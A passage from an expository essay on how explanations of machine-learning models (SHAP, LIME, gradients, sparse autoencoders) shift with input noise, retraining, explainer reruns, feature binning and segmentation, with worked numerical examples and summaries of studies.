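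Small changes to each input can add up to a noticeable change in the gradients, partly because there are so many inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model $f = g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curve $g$. Changing the inputs by $\delta$ changes each gradient by the fraction $(w \cdot \delta)\, g''/g'$. If all $d$ weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Raising every input by a tiny $\varepsilon$ then gives $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is $10\varepsilon$ for a hundred inputs and $100\varepsilon$ for ten thousand.

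In this simple model, however, every gradient changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the inputs does not change. The change to the input that most affects the explanation is also the one that most affects the prediction. Neither has to be true in deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues show mathematically that the two directions of change differ in a two-layer network, and they measured the angle between them for 1,000 small images on a trained network. The directions can be at right angles, so an attacker can change an explanation without changing the label, and a network with robust predictions may still have fragile explanations.

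Image noise is a more common problem than deliberate attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on medical images with reduced contrast, JPEG compression or speckle. Reducing the contrast lowered one network's accuracy on skin lesions only from 91% to 90%. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps for the original and altered images averaged 0.95 with Grad-CAM++ but 0.62 with SmoothGrad. The two methods did about equally well when the comparison used the plain distance between the maps. Compression cut the same network's accuracy to 77%, so one would expect the explanations to change. The contrast result also needs some care, because individual scores may have changed even though average accuracy barely did.

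Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two heatmaps to the model, not the method. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and the heatmaps differ because those sensitivities differ. For example, with $\max(a, b)$, adding 0.005 to $a$ raises the score at $(1.01, 1)$ but not at $(1, 1.01)$.

If a faithful explanation has to change as abruptly as the model does, as Bove and colleagues argue, then similar inputs should not always get similar explanations. Reporting equal credit for $a$ and $b$ whenever they are nearly equal would make the explanations stable, but it would hide the fact that the model ignores the smaller feature. Similarly, if a bank's model drops its score sharply for incomes under £30,000, an applicant on £29,900 needs to know about that drop, and an explanation that barely changed between £29,900 and £30,100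 would conceal it.

I​t seems to me that the objection is right about gradients, though it doesn't excuse every movement. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The average is a perfectly good answer to "what matters around here?", and it becomes misleading only if somebody presents it as the answer to "what matters exactly here?". There is also a limit to how much movement a model's jaggedness can justify, and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked it out for methods that remove features. For exact Shapley values $\phi$, with reference values or average data in place of absent features,

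$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the model anywhere and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance.

For $\max(a, b)$, $L$ is 1 and our two inputs are 0.014 apart, so the Shapley values can move by at most 0.04. They move by 0.014, from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$. Gradient methods have no such guarantee unless the gradient changes slowly, which explains why they reverse completely on the same model. Lin and colleagues say their bound is often far too loose for real networks. It also limits only how much the Shapley values change, not whether their ranking changes. In the example, each value moved by only 0.01, but the top feature changed from $a$ to $b$.

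Lin and colleagues conclude that robust attributions depend largely on robust models. When they trained networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, which tends to make a model's output change less sharply with its input, the explanations moved less under small input changes. Explanations stabilized this way misrepresent the model less than explanations smoothed afterwards, because the model itself becomes smoother. However, a model trained this way may make different decisions from the original.

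In tabular data, it is also harder to define a "nearby" input, because randomly nudging someone's job category makes little sense. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, use close counterfactuals as the neighbours. They start from the premise that small, realistic changes to an input can shift the attributions a great deal. For each case, they generate plausible altered versions with several random seeds, discard duplicates and keep the $K$ nearest. They then measure how far each feature's SHAP value moves, using the log-odds as the score and the same background data throughout. They test this on four datasets common in fairness research and several kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and compare how stable the explanations are across groups of people.

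Fixing the score and the background is good design because it keeps the question the same for both inputs. But a counterfactual has a different outcome from the original input, so at least some of the change in the explanation reflects how the model behaves. In the logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum, so with this kind of background a feature's SHAP value changes by exactly its weight times the change in the feature. A large change means that the applicant's data changed a lot or that the model gives that feature a large weight. Either may matter for fairness, but this isn't instability in the explanation. With the neural networks and trees, one would have to check how the model responds around both inputs before deciding whether the explanation is unstable.

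### A retrained model

Neural network training starts from random weights, processes the examples in random order and often switches off random units, a technique called dropout. Two training runs on the same data therefore produce different models, often with nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's.

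Equally good models can have different explanations. Suppose $a = b$ for every applicant, perhaps because two databases record the same debt. The models $f = a$ and $f' = b$ then give the same output for every applicant, so they are equally accurate. But at $(1, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the shares are $(1, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 1)$ for $f'$. The models' outputs differ only at inputs where $a \neq b$, such as $(1, 0)$, which never occur in the data.

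Whether that difference matters depends on what might happen later. A bank that plans to shut down one of the databases needs to know which one its model uses. The difference disappears if the method fills in an absent feature with the value that the present features imply. The method then infers $b = 1$ from $a = 1$ and gives the two features equal credit in both models. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that when absent features are filled in this way, the attributions of two models can differ only as far as the models differ on realistic inputs, while with fixed reference values or averages, differences at unrealistic inputs count too.

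Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, investigated which kind of randomness matters most. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data or only in the dropout, plus pools in which all three varied. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two datasets of small images. Networks in the same pool usually had similar accuracy. On the spoken letters, for example, each pool averaged about 86%, with a standard deviation of between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points.

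Apicella and colleagues took pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave the same label to the same input, and counted how many top features their explanations shared. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout did. On images, the effects of the three changes were closer in size. The images were also tested with a different kind of network, so it is unclear whether the data or the network accounts for this.

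A larger Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more disagreement. On tabular data, varying the starting weights tended to give the smallest sets and the most disagreement within them. The networks also disagreed about labels, with at least two networks in the set giving different answers for up to half of the images in one dataset. Adding networks to the comparison can raise this share but cannot lower it. Even so, the result shows that networks with similar average accuracy can disagree on individual images.

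Two of the four methods in the study, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, depend only on the function a network computes. If their output differs between two networks, the networks must compute different functions, even when they agree on the label. These changes therefore reflect real differences between models, although, as with the duplicate debt record, the differences may occur at inputs no applicant will ever have. Apicella and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation, whose output can change with a network's internal structure alone, so part of the change there could be instability.

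Models trained for the same task can rank features very differently. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's next action from a description of the traffic around it, and ranked more than 40 features by their SHAP values for each model. On a scale where 1 means all models rank the features identically and 0 means no agreement, 100 tree-based models scored 0.32 on average and 32 graph neural networks scored 0.07. Counting only correct predictions raised these scores to 0.40 and 0.14. The tree-based models agreed much more on which few features mattered most, so much of their disagreement was probably about features that hardly mattered. Rerunning SHAP on a single model would show how much of the disagreement was sampling noise.

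Spieker and colleagues suggest asking why a good model could make a given prediction, rather than why this particular model made it. That is worth asking, especially for someone who studies traffic and doesn't care about any particular model. But if a bank's model refuses an applicant, the average explanation from 99 other models that the bank never used won't tell her why. It might show her that the stated reason depended on chance in the training run, which she would also like to know.

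### A second run

Running the same explainer twice on the same model and input can give different explanations if the explainer samples at random. A plain gradient is the same each time, but LIME's weights change with each new draw of altered copies. SHAP can sample at random in two places. With many features, it tries only some of the $2^d$ groups, and it usually fills in absent features from a sample of background rows, often 100, instead of the whole training set.

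Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the result with two sets of random seeds. One controlled the training of the model and the other the choice of background rows, so they could vary either while holding the other fixed. For each test case they made five runs with 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs. The table gives results for one neural network, the FT-Transformer, when only the explainer was rerun:

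| Dataset | Training rows | Features | Top three features differ | Top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 790 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 313 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On a fourth dataset, of incomes, the top three features differed in 24% of comparisons. The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, where two runs on the same borrower and model gave different top features in over 40% of comparisons. Ten features form only 1,024 groups, and SHAP evaluated them all, so the differences came from the choice of background rows.

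Yet the SHAP values themselves hardly changed. On Give Me Some Credit, they differed on average by no more than 0.01 from the values computed with the full training set. Almost no comparison on any dataset exceeded the distance threshold that Hwang and colleagues derived from random attributions. The contrast is a little unfair because the two thresholds were not equally strict. With ten features, their formula counts a change in the values only if the distance is above about 0.125, whereas any change in which features are in the top three counts. The contrast is still real, and simple arithmetic explains it.

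Merrick and Taly proved that a Shapley value relative to $K$ background rows is the average of $K$ values, one for each row. If those values have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{K}$. Suppose $s$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 100, so the noise is 0.01, and the top two features have true shares of 0.055 and 0.050. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, a single run puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time, and two runs give different orders 46% of the time. A change in a share from 0.055 to 0.065 is small, but the applicant sees a ranked list, and the order of its first two entries is close to random. With 1,600 rows, the noise falls to 0.0025 and two runs give different orders 14% of the time. Hwang and colleagues found a similar improvement on Give Me Some Credit, where the same increase in rows cut changes in the top three from 49%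 to 19%.

For the same reason, a confident prediction needn't have a stable explanation. Stability depends on the gaps between the features' shares, which can be small however confident the prediction is. One applicant in the German Credit data had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the credit amount's rank varied from first to sixth. This is an extreme case, but for the median applicant in that dataset, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

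The clearest case of instability is when two runs of one explainer give different results. Each run compares the applicant with a sample of 100 rows meant to represent all the applicants, so the difference between two samples is noise. Strictly speaking, each sample is a different reference and each run answers a slightly different question, but the intended question is how the applicant compares with all the applicants.

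One popular remedy is to summarise the training data in 100 typical profiles, using a method called K-means, instead of sampling it. Reruns then give much the same list. But for decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from those for the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. The profiles define a different reference, so users who adopt them to remove noise also change the question, perhaps without realising it. Fixing the random seed is no better, because it repeats the same draw every time and hides how much another draw would differ.

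### Measuring the noise floor

The *noise floor* is how much an explanation changes when the same method runs again with only the random seed changed. Measuring it means holding fixed the model, the input, the score and the population that the reference rows come from, repeating the explanation with several seeds, and comparing every pair of runs. The comparison should be based on the output the reader will use. If the applicant gets three reasons, it should measure how often those reasons change, because they can change even when the SHAP values move little on average. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting each feature's range of values and ranks, and how often it reaches the top three. Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs share runs, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons.

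To interpret how an explanation changes with a nearby input or a retrained model, we first need to know how much it changes when the explainer is run again on the same model and input. Hwang and colleagues generally found that retraining the model changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. A bank with tens of thousands of customers might explain one refusal before and after retraining, running SHAP once each time, and see the main reason change from income to debt. It might conclude that the new model weighs these factors differently, but running SHAP again on the old model could have produced the same change.

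## How does the way inputs are divided change the explanation?

More reruns can make an applicant's list of reasons more stable, but they don't determine what counts as one reason. Her savings may enter the explanation as two balances or one total, her age as a number of years or a range, and her scanned payslip as patches of similar pixels or lines of text. People often make these choices of granularity for convenience, long before anyone asks for an explanation.

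### Two accounts or one pot of savings

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has an income and has money in at least one of two savings accounts. An applicant has all three, and we compare her with somebody who has none of them. To get the Shapley values, we add her features in every possible order and note which one turns the refusal into a loan:

| Order | Feature that secures the loan |
|---|---|
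| Income, account 1, account 2 | Account 1 |
| Income, account 2, account 1 | Account 2 |
| Account 1, income, account 2 | Income |
| Account 2, income, account 1 | Income |
| Account 1, account 2, income | Income |
| Account 2, account 1, income | Income |

Income gets the credit in four of the six orders and each account in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the bank's software adds the two balances together first, only two features remain, income and savings. Whichever comes second secures the loan, so each gets a share of 1/2. The bank still lends to the same people, but savings now look as important as income, whereas the two accounts listed separately had a combined share only half as large as income's.

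Income gets less of the credit because merging the accounts rules out the two orders in which income falls between them. Income got the credit in both of those orders, so it drops from four orders out of six to two out of four.

The gap grows with the number of accounts. If money in any one of nine accounts is enough, income gets the credit in every ordering except those where it comes first, so its share is 9/10 and the nine accounts split the other 1/10. If the accounts are merged into one feature, "savings", that feature gets 1/2. Merging can also lower the accounts' total share. If the bank requires money in both of two accounts, each of the three features gets 1/3, and merging the accounts cuts their total from 2/3 to 1/2.

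A little algebra shows when merging is safe. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the original rule (either account will do) is

$$f = ia + ib - iab$$

where $i$ is income and $a$ and $b$ are the accounts. The Shapley value divides each product equally among the features in it. Income therefore gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$. After the merger, the last product has only two parties, income and savings, so income gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. The products $ia$ and $ib$ cause no trouble, because each contains only one account. In general, the totals survive if no product contains two or more of the merged features together with a feature from outside the group. An additive model meets this condition because it has no products at all, but nobody can count on it in a deep network.

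Even when the totals survive, the ranking may not, as with the three credit cards that may outrank income only once somebody combines them.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem with totals. Applied to the formula above as a smooth function, it also gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but merged savings get 1/3, the sum of the two accounts' shares. This is because both accounts rise together on a straight path from the reference to the input, whether or not we call them one feature. However, the method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for a model built from yes-or-no rules, such as a decision tree.

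### Ages in ranges, people in categories

Data teams routinely group continuous values such as age into ranges, or bins. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects SHAP. (This is not the 2026 study on repeated SHAP runs.) Its example is a lender with four people on file, aged 30, 40, 50 and 40.

We can put numbers on their example by assuming a linear model in which each year of age adds one point. The average age is 40, so age contributes −10 to the score of Ann, who is 30. If we group the ages into "under 50" and "50 or over" and replace each person's age with the median of their group, 40 or 50, Ann counts as 40 and the average rises to 42.5. Her age then contributes only −2.5, because being 30 is unusual among these people but being under 50 is common.

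Hwang and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on census data from Virginia to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a share of 0.99. When they sorted age into 12 equal-width bins, again with medians, and kept the same model and explainer, its share fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place.

That is a single case chosen as an illustration. In a larger experiment, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on binned ages and found that age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. The dataset has only eight features, so the rankings must count encoded columns instead. Most models can't take a word like "teacher" as input, so the usual preparation, one-hot encoding, gives each possible value of a category such as occupation its own yes-or-no column. A fall of 20 places may therefore mean that age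 slipped behind many columns from a few other features, and the fall would look smaller if those features were divided into fewer columns.

With one-hot encoding, the same fact can also appear twice in an explanation. Hwang and colleagues describe a non-smoker whose low risk of lung cancer is attributed both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. For race, they add up the shares of all the columns, which makes the list readable but doesn't necessarily give the share race would have had as a single feature. Separate columns also allow SHAP to test impossible combinations, such as someone who is neither a smoker nor a non-smoker.

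Merging categories can hide a feature's importance almost completely. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, the importance of race fell close to zero when Hwang and colleagues put White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another. For 98% of people, the shares still added up to the model's original decision, so checking the total would not have revealed the problem. The merged feature can only show whether it mattered that someone was "White or Black" rather than "Asian or other". An auditor checking whether the model treated Black applicants worse than White ones would learn nothing from it, and a company might choose the categories for that reason.

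None of these results say how much of the movement is noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured that as well. Patel trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on an older set of US census data and then froze it. For the same 120 people, SHAP and LIME explained the forest's predictions with age in years and with age in 3, 5 or 10 bins. The bins either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people, and the midpoint stood for everyone in the bin. The table compares the typical change in age's share with each method's noise floor:

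| Bins | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's number for age changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two, both with the coarsest bins. (When Patel measured age's share as a fraction of all the shares, only one LIME condition remained above the noise.) A ratio below 1 means that somebody who compared two ordinary LIME runs couldn't distinguish the effect of the bins from the effect of rerunning the program. Binning could still have affected LIME in those conditions, because Patel used the same random draws for the binned and unbinned explanations, and different draws to measure the noise.

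But the rankings hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the lists before and after binning never fell below 0.979, and the top three features stayed the same for the typical person in every condition. The largest typical change in the SHAP value for age, which occurred with three equal-width bins, was only about two percentage points of probability.

Both studies found that binning changes the number for age, but age fell from first to fifth place in one study while the rankings barely moved in Patel's. A feature's rank depends on what else is in the list. Patel kept the one-hot columns inside the model, so the explainers ranked 12 whole features. In a list of many small fragments, the same change in age's number could move it past far more entries. The 20-place shifts also came from retrained models, and when Patel retrained a forest on binned ages, SHAP's number for age moved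 about twice as far as it had with the frozen one. Patel's figures also describe the typical person. With three equal-width bins, age itself moved by at least one place for 80% of people, so a fall of four places for one person in another dataset doesn't contradict them. Patel tested one feature, one dataset and one kind of model, and a model whose top features have closer scores might well behave differently.

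Patel also points out that binning changes the model's input even when the model stays the same. With three equal-width bins, the forest receives an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. Because binning changes each age separately, the result is the same whether it happens before or after SHAP mixes the person's values with those of somebody in the background data. Explaining the frozen model with binned ages therefore gives exactly the same result as explaining it without bins after replacing the person's age, and every age in the background data, with the midpoint of its bin.

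SHAP's number therefore moves because the method is correctly explaining the prediction for a slightly different person, compared with a slightly different group, rather than because of instability. The mistake is presenting that as an explanation for the original applicant. The usual tests won't show that the person and group have changed, because the forest's predictions hardly changed. Its decision was different for at most 5.8% of the 120 people, and its ability to separate high earners from low earners was almost the same. Yet for 45% to 94% of the people, depending on the bins, the decision stayed the same while SHAP's number for age moved further than it did in 95% of reruns.

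People who run the software may not know that it bins their data. Patel notes that the LIME library, by default, sorts every continuous feature into four groups before it fits its line. Patel switched this off to keep LIME from binning the ages that were supposed to stay unbinned.

### Segments of an image

LIME's users usually divide an image into patches with a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This works well enough for a photograph of a dog on grass, but less well for a printed page, whose headings, columns and boxes all have much the same colours.

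Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and used LIME to explain its decisions about invoices, budgets and forms. They compared dividing the page with Quickshift and SLIC, two standard colour-grouping algorithms, with using a plain grid, boxes from a text-recognition program around each piece of text, or combinations of the grid and boxes.

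| Segments | Agreement between runs | Fit of LIME's line ($R^2$) | Confidence as top segments return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes with 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Text boxes with 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The agreement column gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. For the last column, Telnoff and colleagues blacked out the page, restored the segments from most to least important, and averaged the network's confidence in its original answer across the steps. A high value means the top segments are enough to recover that answer.

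Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments should follow the structure of a document. The last column supports this, since text boxes did best there. But the most repeatable explanations came from the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the layout of the text and can cut a word in half. The grid has only 16 segments. LIME estimates one weight for each segment from a limited number of altered copies, so with more segments it has less evidence for each weight. Consistent with this, agreement between runs fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer, and rose when LIME used more copies. Some of the damage from bad segments is therefore noise that extra computing can reduce.

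Using more copies can't help when a segment has the wrong boundaries. Many pages in this collection carry an identification code, and earlier research had found that networks use these codes as a shortcut instead of using the rest of the page. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC segments, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and on one page it ranked 71st. Anyone who relied on the SLIC explanations would probably have missed the shortcut.

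Telnoff and colleagues blame SLIC for combining the small code with the blank paper around it. But in one of their examples, SLIC cut the code into several pieces, which can also make it look less important. If the network can recognise the document from either half of the code, neither half looks important while the other is visible, as with the two savings accounts. The comparison is also one-sided, because it starts from pages where the text boxes had succeeded. It would miss any pages where SLIC ranks the code first and the text boxes don't.

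In an earlier study, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) showed that the choice of segments can change LIME's explanation considerably. They used images of blood cells infected with malaria, and compared LIME's top segment with the area that a person had marked as relevant. On a scale where 1 means that the two areas coincide, the overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default Quickshift segments, 0.89 after they tuned Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with an algorithm called Compact-Watershed. However, they tuned the segments to maximise this overlap, and a network may rely on different areas than a person would, so the results don't establish which explanation is faithful to the network.

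Judging that requires knowing which pixels the model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight in a network by hand so that it only counted pixels of certain colours. They then scored LIME on how well its map matched the pixels the network used. With segments from SAM, a large neural network trained to outline objects, LIME scored above 0.6. It scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift, and below the pass mark of 0.5 with the Felzenszwalb algorithm. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same number, so when a segment straddles an object and its background, LIME must be wrong about one of them.

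No segmentation algorithm is best in every case. Felzenszwalb did much better than the default Quickshift on the malaria images but worse than Quickshift on the hand-built network, and SLIC did well on blood cells but poorly on documents. Anyone looking for a small object therefore has to check the actual image for a segment that could contain the object and little else.

### Words or sentences

Even in text, where words and sentences have boundaries, we must choose which of the two to use, and that choice can make a question unanswerable. In Yin and Neubig's prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the important word was "dog" for one contrast and "stop" for another. An explanation by sentences would attribute the prediction to the whole sentence in both cases, so it couldn't show this difference.

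Deleting single words from a long prompt may not show which information a language model uses. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting one word from either may change nothing, since the model can read the fact in the other. Deleting words also tends to leave ungrammatical text, and the model may react to the broken grammar rather than the missing information.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, compared word segments with sentence segments in their system, which traces a statement in an AI agent's reply back to the earlier messages it depends on. The system scores every segment of the conversation so far and gives each message its highest segment score. The comparison used 122 statements from two datasets, one language model and three ways to calculate the scores.

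Whether words or sentences worked better depended on the scoring method. The simplest method averages the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With sentences instead of words, its accuracy at recovering the links between messages improved by 0.16 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second method, which learns how to weight the attention, improved by 0.11 on the first dataset but had mixed results on the other. A third method, which scores random subsets of the conversation, did better with words, which raised the proportion of original sources it found by 0.28 on one of the datasets.

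Tang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words. A single comma can therefore determine the score of a whole message when the segments are words, but it has less effect when it is part of a sentence segment. The method that draws random subsets benefits from small segments because it can include or leave out content more precisely, but they also make it much slower because more segments require more runs of the model.

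This test is small, and its reference answers are links that language models annotated and people partly checked. It also measures how accurately each segment size finds the annotated sources, not how much an explanation changes with segment size. Still, it is a good reason not to copy a segment size from a study that used a different attribution method.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that a sentence is the smallest unit worth crediting, because it expresses a complete thought while a token by itself is ambiguous. This is reasonable if the reader wants to know which part of a report an answer came from. It is less convincing when a single word matters. If the "not" in "The applicant has not missed a payment" had no effect on the model's output, a score for the whole sentence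 would not reveal the error.

Adding up word scores to get a score for a sentence isn't safe either. Rezaee and colleagues did this to compare their method with several older ones. If one word in a sentence scores +3 and another −3, the sentence gets 0, the same as a sentence that the model ignored. Unless the words meet the condition for safe merging, the sum of their scores isn't the score that the sentence would have received as a single unit.

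### How far around the input?

The range of inputs that an explanation covers is also a level of detail. Suppose a model's score is $f(x) = x^3 - x$. At $x = 0$ the slope is −1, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the score. But the straight line that best fits the function between −2 and 2 has a slope of +1.4, so someone who summarises the function with this line will conclude that increasing $x$ raises the score.

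For a range from $-w$ to $w$, the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$\frac{\int_{-w}^{w} x\,f(x)\,dx}{\int_{-w}^{w} x^2\,dx} = \frac{3}{5}w^2 - 1$$

It is −0.4 for $w = 1$, zero for $w \approx 1.29$ and +1.4 for $w = 2$. At $w \approx 1.29$, the summary would be that $x$ has no effect, although the score changes almost everywhere in the range.

LIME fits lines of this kind, and its setting $\sigma$ determines how wide a neighbourhood the line covers. With copies spread evenly and weights $\exp(-x^2/\sigma^2)$, the slope for our function is $1.5\sigma^2 - 1$, which changes sign at $\sigma \approx 0.82$. Moving $\sigma$ from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore switches the feature from counting against the applicant to counting for her in the explanation, even though the model and the input stay the same.

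The effect of the width also depends on how the features are divided. The bank in the earlier example requires an income and money in at least one of two accounts. If $\sigma$ is tiny, only the original and the copies with one feature missing count noticeably. Removing income loses the loan, while removing either account alone changes nothing, so LIME's weights are 1 for income and 0 for each account. If all copies count equally and the line has an intercept, the weights are 3/4 for income and 1/4 for each account. When the accounts are merged into a single savings feature, a tiny $\sigma$ gives income and savings a weight of 1 each, because losing either one loses the loan, and counting all copies equally gives them 1/2 each. Savings can therefore look irrelevant or exactly as important as income, depending on the width and the division of features, neither of which the applicant sees.

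The narrow extreme is the leave-one-out method, and the wide extreme gives Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Lin and colleagues count both as special cases of LIME, and note that LIME's default settings for tables, images and text are close to limiting cases in which it becomes another method. Someone who uses the defaults may therefore not be using an intermediate neighbourhood.

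For images, the neighbourhood can be much wider than the word "local" suggests. In the document study, each segment had a 50% chance of being blacked out in any copy, so on a page with 100 segments, nearly every copy is missing between 35 and 65. LIME gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, but it almost never draws one that is very close, so the line describes how the network reacts to pages that are about half black.

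The width of LIME's neighbourhood may also explain why binning moved SHAP's number for age so much more than LIME's. In a model with binned ages, the score is flat within each bin and jumps at the boundaries. A line fitted across several bins averages the jumps into a slope much like the one for unbinned ages, whereas a line fitted inside a single bin would have no slope. Patel suggests testing this by narrowing LIME's neighbourhood until it is smaller than a bin. If averaging is the cause, the effect of binning should then appear in LIME's number. If it doesn't, the more likely causes are noise in LIME or a difference in what the two methods calculate. SHAP's shares have to add up to the change in the score, but LIME's intercept can include part of that change.

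A poor fit can be a sign that a neighbourhood is too wide for a straight line. For $x^3 - x$, the line accounts for about 64% of the variation in the score between −2 and 2, and almost all of it near 0. In Patel's experiment the median was about 55%, and for documents with SLIC segments the average was 22%. But a good fit isn't enough to choose a width, because a line nearly always fits a very narrow neighbourhood well and may not describe the effect of realistic changes. An applicant who could earn £200 more a year needs the slope close to her present income. If she is considering a job that pays £10,000 more, she needs a range that includes the new salary, and for a model that bends like $x^3 - x$ the advice may be the opposite.

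## Is there a right level of detail inside a neural network?

Pixels, sentences and age ranges are divisions that people impose on a model's input. A network also has parts of its own, and researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to use them to explain the steps it takes between input and output. These researchers disagree about what the parts are, so explaining a network in terms of its parts may still require choosing how to divide it.

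### Neurons and directions

The obvious candidate for the right level of detail is the *neuron*, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total and passes on one number, its activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, $h$, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many researchers stopped treating neurons as the right level because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

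One proposed reason is *superposition*, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must store three features, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. It can give each feature a *direction* in the space of activations, with 120° between any two, so that $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. Reading along the first direction then gives

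$$w_1 \cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$$

If only one feature is present at a time, setting negative readings to zero recovers all three features exactly. But each neuron responds to at least two features, so someone who studied each neuron separately would see only mixtures of features.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to find such directions. It rewrites the activations as a few active units, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

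$$u = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, u + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $u$ lists how active each latent is, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero or does something similar, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(u)$$

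The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises having many active latents, often by adding up their activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Someone has to choose $\lambda$ and the number of latents, known as the dictionary size. The formula doesn't reward latents for matching units that the network uses, if it has any.

### When a latent splits or goes missing

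A larger dictionary often divides one concept among several latents, which is known as *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. In one dictionary, they found two latents for words that begin with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. They don't consider this a problem, because either a single "starts with L" latent or a pair may be more useful, depending on the context.

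But splitting doesn't necessarily reveal finer structure in the network. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two underlying features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. The objective can therefore favour a finer division even when the data has no finer structure.

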